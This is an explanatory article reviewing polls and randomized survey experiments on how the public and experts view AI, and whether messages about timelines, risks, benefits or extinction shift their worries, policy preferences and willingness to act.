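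The public and experts worry equally about the faults of existing AI systems, such as errors and bias. They disagree about how AI will affect work and relationships, which requires predicting how society will respond. The public isn't always more pessimistic about jobs, however. 33% of US adults expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, who were presumably thinking of self-driving trucks. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

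These experts were authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, some of which covered policy and ethics, who chose to answer. Most people who build a career in AI like the technology and stand to gain from it. Men were also much more positive than women (63% to 36%), and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

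People can be enthusiastic about AI in daily life and still fear a catastrophe. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so experts' answers also depend on the wording.

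### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50% of people in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any country. The median was 34%, and South Korea's share was 16%. Familiarity with AI can't be the main reason for Americans' concern, because South Koreans also use it heavily.

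Support for slowing AI down varies less, at least among Western countries. Politico also polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain in September 2026, for a total of 12,407 people including the American sample. A Russian report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, gives 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. These are almost certainly the shares who want a pause, since the American figure matches the 48% who favoured one, although the report describes them as the shares worried about uncontrolled development. For Spain it gives only the share who wanted development to continue, which was 39.8%, compared with 31% in the United States.

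## Does hearing that AI is advancing fast change people's minds?

Survey experiments can test whether hearing that AI is advancing fast changes people's minds, because researchers decide at random who reads what. The groups start out alike except for chance differences, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from what they read. Polls can't answer the question because people choose what they read about AI. If people who have read forecasts of rapid progress worry more than others, the forecasts may have worried them, or they may have looked for forecasts because they were already worried.

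The size of those chance differences depends on how many people take part. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers and the two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, chance alone typically produces a difference of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Experiments have mostly found that reading a single message about AI can change how people feel about it, at least for the rest of the survey. Changing what they want governments to do has been much harder.

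### An experiment with three dates

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of AI timelines on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in The Journal of Politics, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment in more detail.

Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten a wide range of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group read a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how confident they were and how much they worried about job loss, and rated several policies.

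Reading a forecast with a shorter timeline generally didn't increase people's concern about job loss, or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Participants who read about rapid development predicted automation somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang didn't consider the change meaningful. When they combined the three forecast groups, people who had read any of the forecasts were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different.

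Only one of the three forecasts, the one for 2060, produced a statistically significant rise in worry about job loss. This doesn't establish that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because if all three forecasts had the same small effect, chance could easily make one result significant and leave the other two just short of significance.

### Why did the forecasts change so little?

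The experiment may have been too small to detect modest effects on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger one, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which suggests how large such effects might be. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a made-up politician's statement about automation and AI. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about vanishing jobs and worse working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced statement raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

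If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a similar yes-or-no question, Menon and Zhang would have had about a two in three chance of detecting a 6.7-point effect from any one forecast, or about an 85% chance if they combined the three forecasts. They would have had about a one in six chance of detecting a 2.6-point effect from any one forecast. So the forecasts probably didn't have a large effect on support for intervention, but they could have had a small one.

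Disbelief is another plausible explanation. Menon and Zhang suggest that a forecast of 2060 may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption, although they didn't test how credible people found each forecast. Suppose someone expects AI to automate their job in 2045 and gives the experts' forecast a tenth of the weight when revising that estimate. A forecast of 2026 would move their estimate to about 2043, and one of 2060 would move it to 2046 or 2047. A gap of three or four years would be hard to detect among guesses that range over decades.

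But disbelief in the early dates doesn't explain why the 2060 forecast raised worry, since that forecast should have reassured the person who expected automation in 2045. Reading about mass job loss probably mattered more than the predicted date.

Some participants may also have already heard that AI was advancing fast. Public concern about AI had jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, so by March 2024 many people in the control group must have come across similar warnings. However, Zhang had found much the same thing before ChatGPT existed. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which raising awareness of workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Familiarity with recent AI news can't explain that result. People may instead base their views on policies such as basic income mostly on what they think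 of taxes, work and government, and hearing that AI will advance sooner than they expected needn't change those views.

Battiston and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. The pessimistic statement increased the general demand for intervention, but support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after all three statements. If readers had been choosing policies to suit the forecast they read, the optimistic and pessimistic statements should have had more distinct effects. Their effects did differ on a robot tax, which was more popular among people who had read the pessimistic statement.

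Feeling personally at risk may also matter. People can easily assume that a list of threatened professions is about other people's jobs. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This suggests that a more personal message can affect at least some policy views. But the workers also saw evidence of what AI could do, which Menon and Zhang's participants did not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personal risk.

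#### What has changed since March 2024

When Menon and Zhang ran their survey, 2026 was two years away and the best public models could reliably do only short tasks. A repeat would need new dates, and people might react to them differently. Understanding AI reported that a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and news like that could make a two-year forecast seem more credible than it did in 2024. But 2026 is almost over and US unemployment is 4.2%, so people who remember the earlier warnings might trust new ones less.

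The public doesn't seem to have moved to very short timelines since the 2024 experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in spring 2026 the public's median date for AI that can reliably do eight-hour software tasks was still 2037. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about how people react to a date they find surprisingly near, but weaker evidence about how they would react after seeing AI do something they had thought impossible.

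### Messages about benefits and harms

Changing the content of a message has had larger effects than changing the date. In May 2024, two months after Menon and Zhang's survey, another group of researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. The table shows how the articles changed answers on seven-point scales, compared with reading only the definition.

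| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a positive effect on jobs, health care and other areas of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Should the federal government regulate AI? | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | no clear change | +0.31 |

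The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the one on benefits. It also slightly reduced people's faith that science overcomes problems rather than creating new ones, while the article on benefits didn't increase that faith.

Comparisons with the control group are less reliable because that group may have kept more careless respondents. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Comparing the two article groups with each other largely avoids this problem, since both lost their fastest readers. Their average expectations of AI's effects were 1.2 points apart, a large difference on a seven-point scale.

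So opinions about AI were not fixed in spring 2024, but the effect on support for regulation was about a quarter of the effect on expectations, which again suggests that policy views are harder to shift. Longer messages may work better than short ones. An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues used a single sentence for or against AI, sometimes with a picture. Support for developing AI was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% with neither.

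#### Content matters more than wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people perceive it. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some versions said that models "think" and "make decisions", while others described the same systems as mechanisms. For almost every question, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two kinds of description.

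Another 97 people read three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage said that AI's "rapid and unpredictable progression" might soon make it as powerful as nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

The change in participants' view of AI's overall effect is more convincing than the change in their view of safety testing, because Hou and colleagues asked exactly the same question about it before and after the reading. They asked different questions about safety testing the second time, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have invited more doubt. This part of the study also had no control group. Still, the evidence that participants changed their view of AI's overall effect was extremely strong, and the few pages they read are the obvious cause.

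The evidence favoured the articles having little or no effect on readers' overall view of whether AI would replace human work. It was inconclusive on whether they changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI. The first result isn't surprising, since the articles were about disasters rather than office jobs. The second is more surprising, because loss of control is central to most arguments about catastrophic risk, but the study may have had too few readers to detect a change.

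### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

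The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group. Dashes mark questions that the experiment didn't include.

| Belief | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
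| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about existential risk took that risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They took immediate harms at least as seriously as the control group did on nearly every measure. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the main evidence for distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some striking results are likely by chance. The fall would have been strong evidence as a single test, but after they corrected for the number of tests, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment then found a small change in the opposite direction. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so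 if extinction stories do make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably slight.

An American survey, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, also supports this. It asked people how far they agreed with several positions on AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Average agreement was 1.4 with a position focused on ethical problems and 1.2 with the view that AI poses a significant danger. People who agreed with one were more likely to agree with the other. Agreement fell to 1.0 when the survey set ethical problems against "speculative" harms, perhaps because many respondents didn't want to choose between them.

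Unlike individuals, who can rate many risks as serious at once, newspapers, legislators and funders have limited space, time and money, so they have to choose among risks. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether it affects funding and regulation. Critics who had institutions in mind could therefore still be right.

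### Which harms would people act on?

Extinction stories may not distract people, but they seem to be a poor way to get them to act. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

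Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The order varied somewhat with age. Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, while people over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs.

Because participants compared the messages with one another, some theme had to come last even if all six were effective. The experiment also had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that even the winning theme would make anyone act. Each theme was tested with only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, so they had good reason to look for the most effective theme. But finding out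 whether a campaign will work requires measuring what people do.

Battiston and colleagues gave participants real petitions to sign on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but only around 3% did. People who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 percentage points less willing to sign than the control group. The pessimistic statement didn't raise willingness, even though it increased demand for intervention. Of those who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition that called for both promoting AI and protecting workers, 36% chose a pessimistic one and 12% chose an optimistic one.

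A fear can therefore be common without making people act. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar problem in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought retraining or protecting their position was their own responsibility, so the high ranking of job messages is less encouraging for campaigners than it looks.

### Showing people evidence of AI's abilities

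Most of these experiments told people what experts or journalists expected. Few showed people how quickly AI had improved and let them draw their own conclusions. The videos in Anelli and colleagues' experiment showed what AI could do, but to learn how fast it was improving, viewers would also have needed to see how an earlier model handled the same task.

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a random half of the participants saw a chart such as METR's before forecasting AI's abilities. In 2020, working through the growth of coronavirus cases step by step made people more supportive of social distancing. The same exercise might work for AI, but the virus could reach those people within weeks, while a doubling in the length of software tasks AI can complete is harder to connect to daily life.

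A public event can give people far more evidence than a survey, but it is much harder for researchers to learn from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, which is consistent with familiar arguments having less effect, but they may also have started with higher estimates and had less room to raise them.

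These are large changes, but the audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a talk on something else. Attendees might also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who had just argued that AI was dangerous. Randomly inviting half of a group of volunteers, and surveying everyone before and after, would have separated the event's effect from most of these other explanations.

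Researchers took all the measurements above soon after people read, watched or heard something, and didn't check weeks later whether the effect had lasted. In experiments on other political subjects, the effect of a single message often fades within weeks. But someone who reads about a new AI breakthrough every few days may gradually change their mind, even if no single story has much effect. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey couldn't track such changes.

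Two newer trials may fill some of the gaps. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. They would then measure views on jobs, redistribution and AI regulation, and whether people opted in to learning new skills. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a trial on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. The trial is due to finish on 30 September 2026, and the researchers kept its design confidential so that participants wouldn't find out what it was testing.
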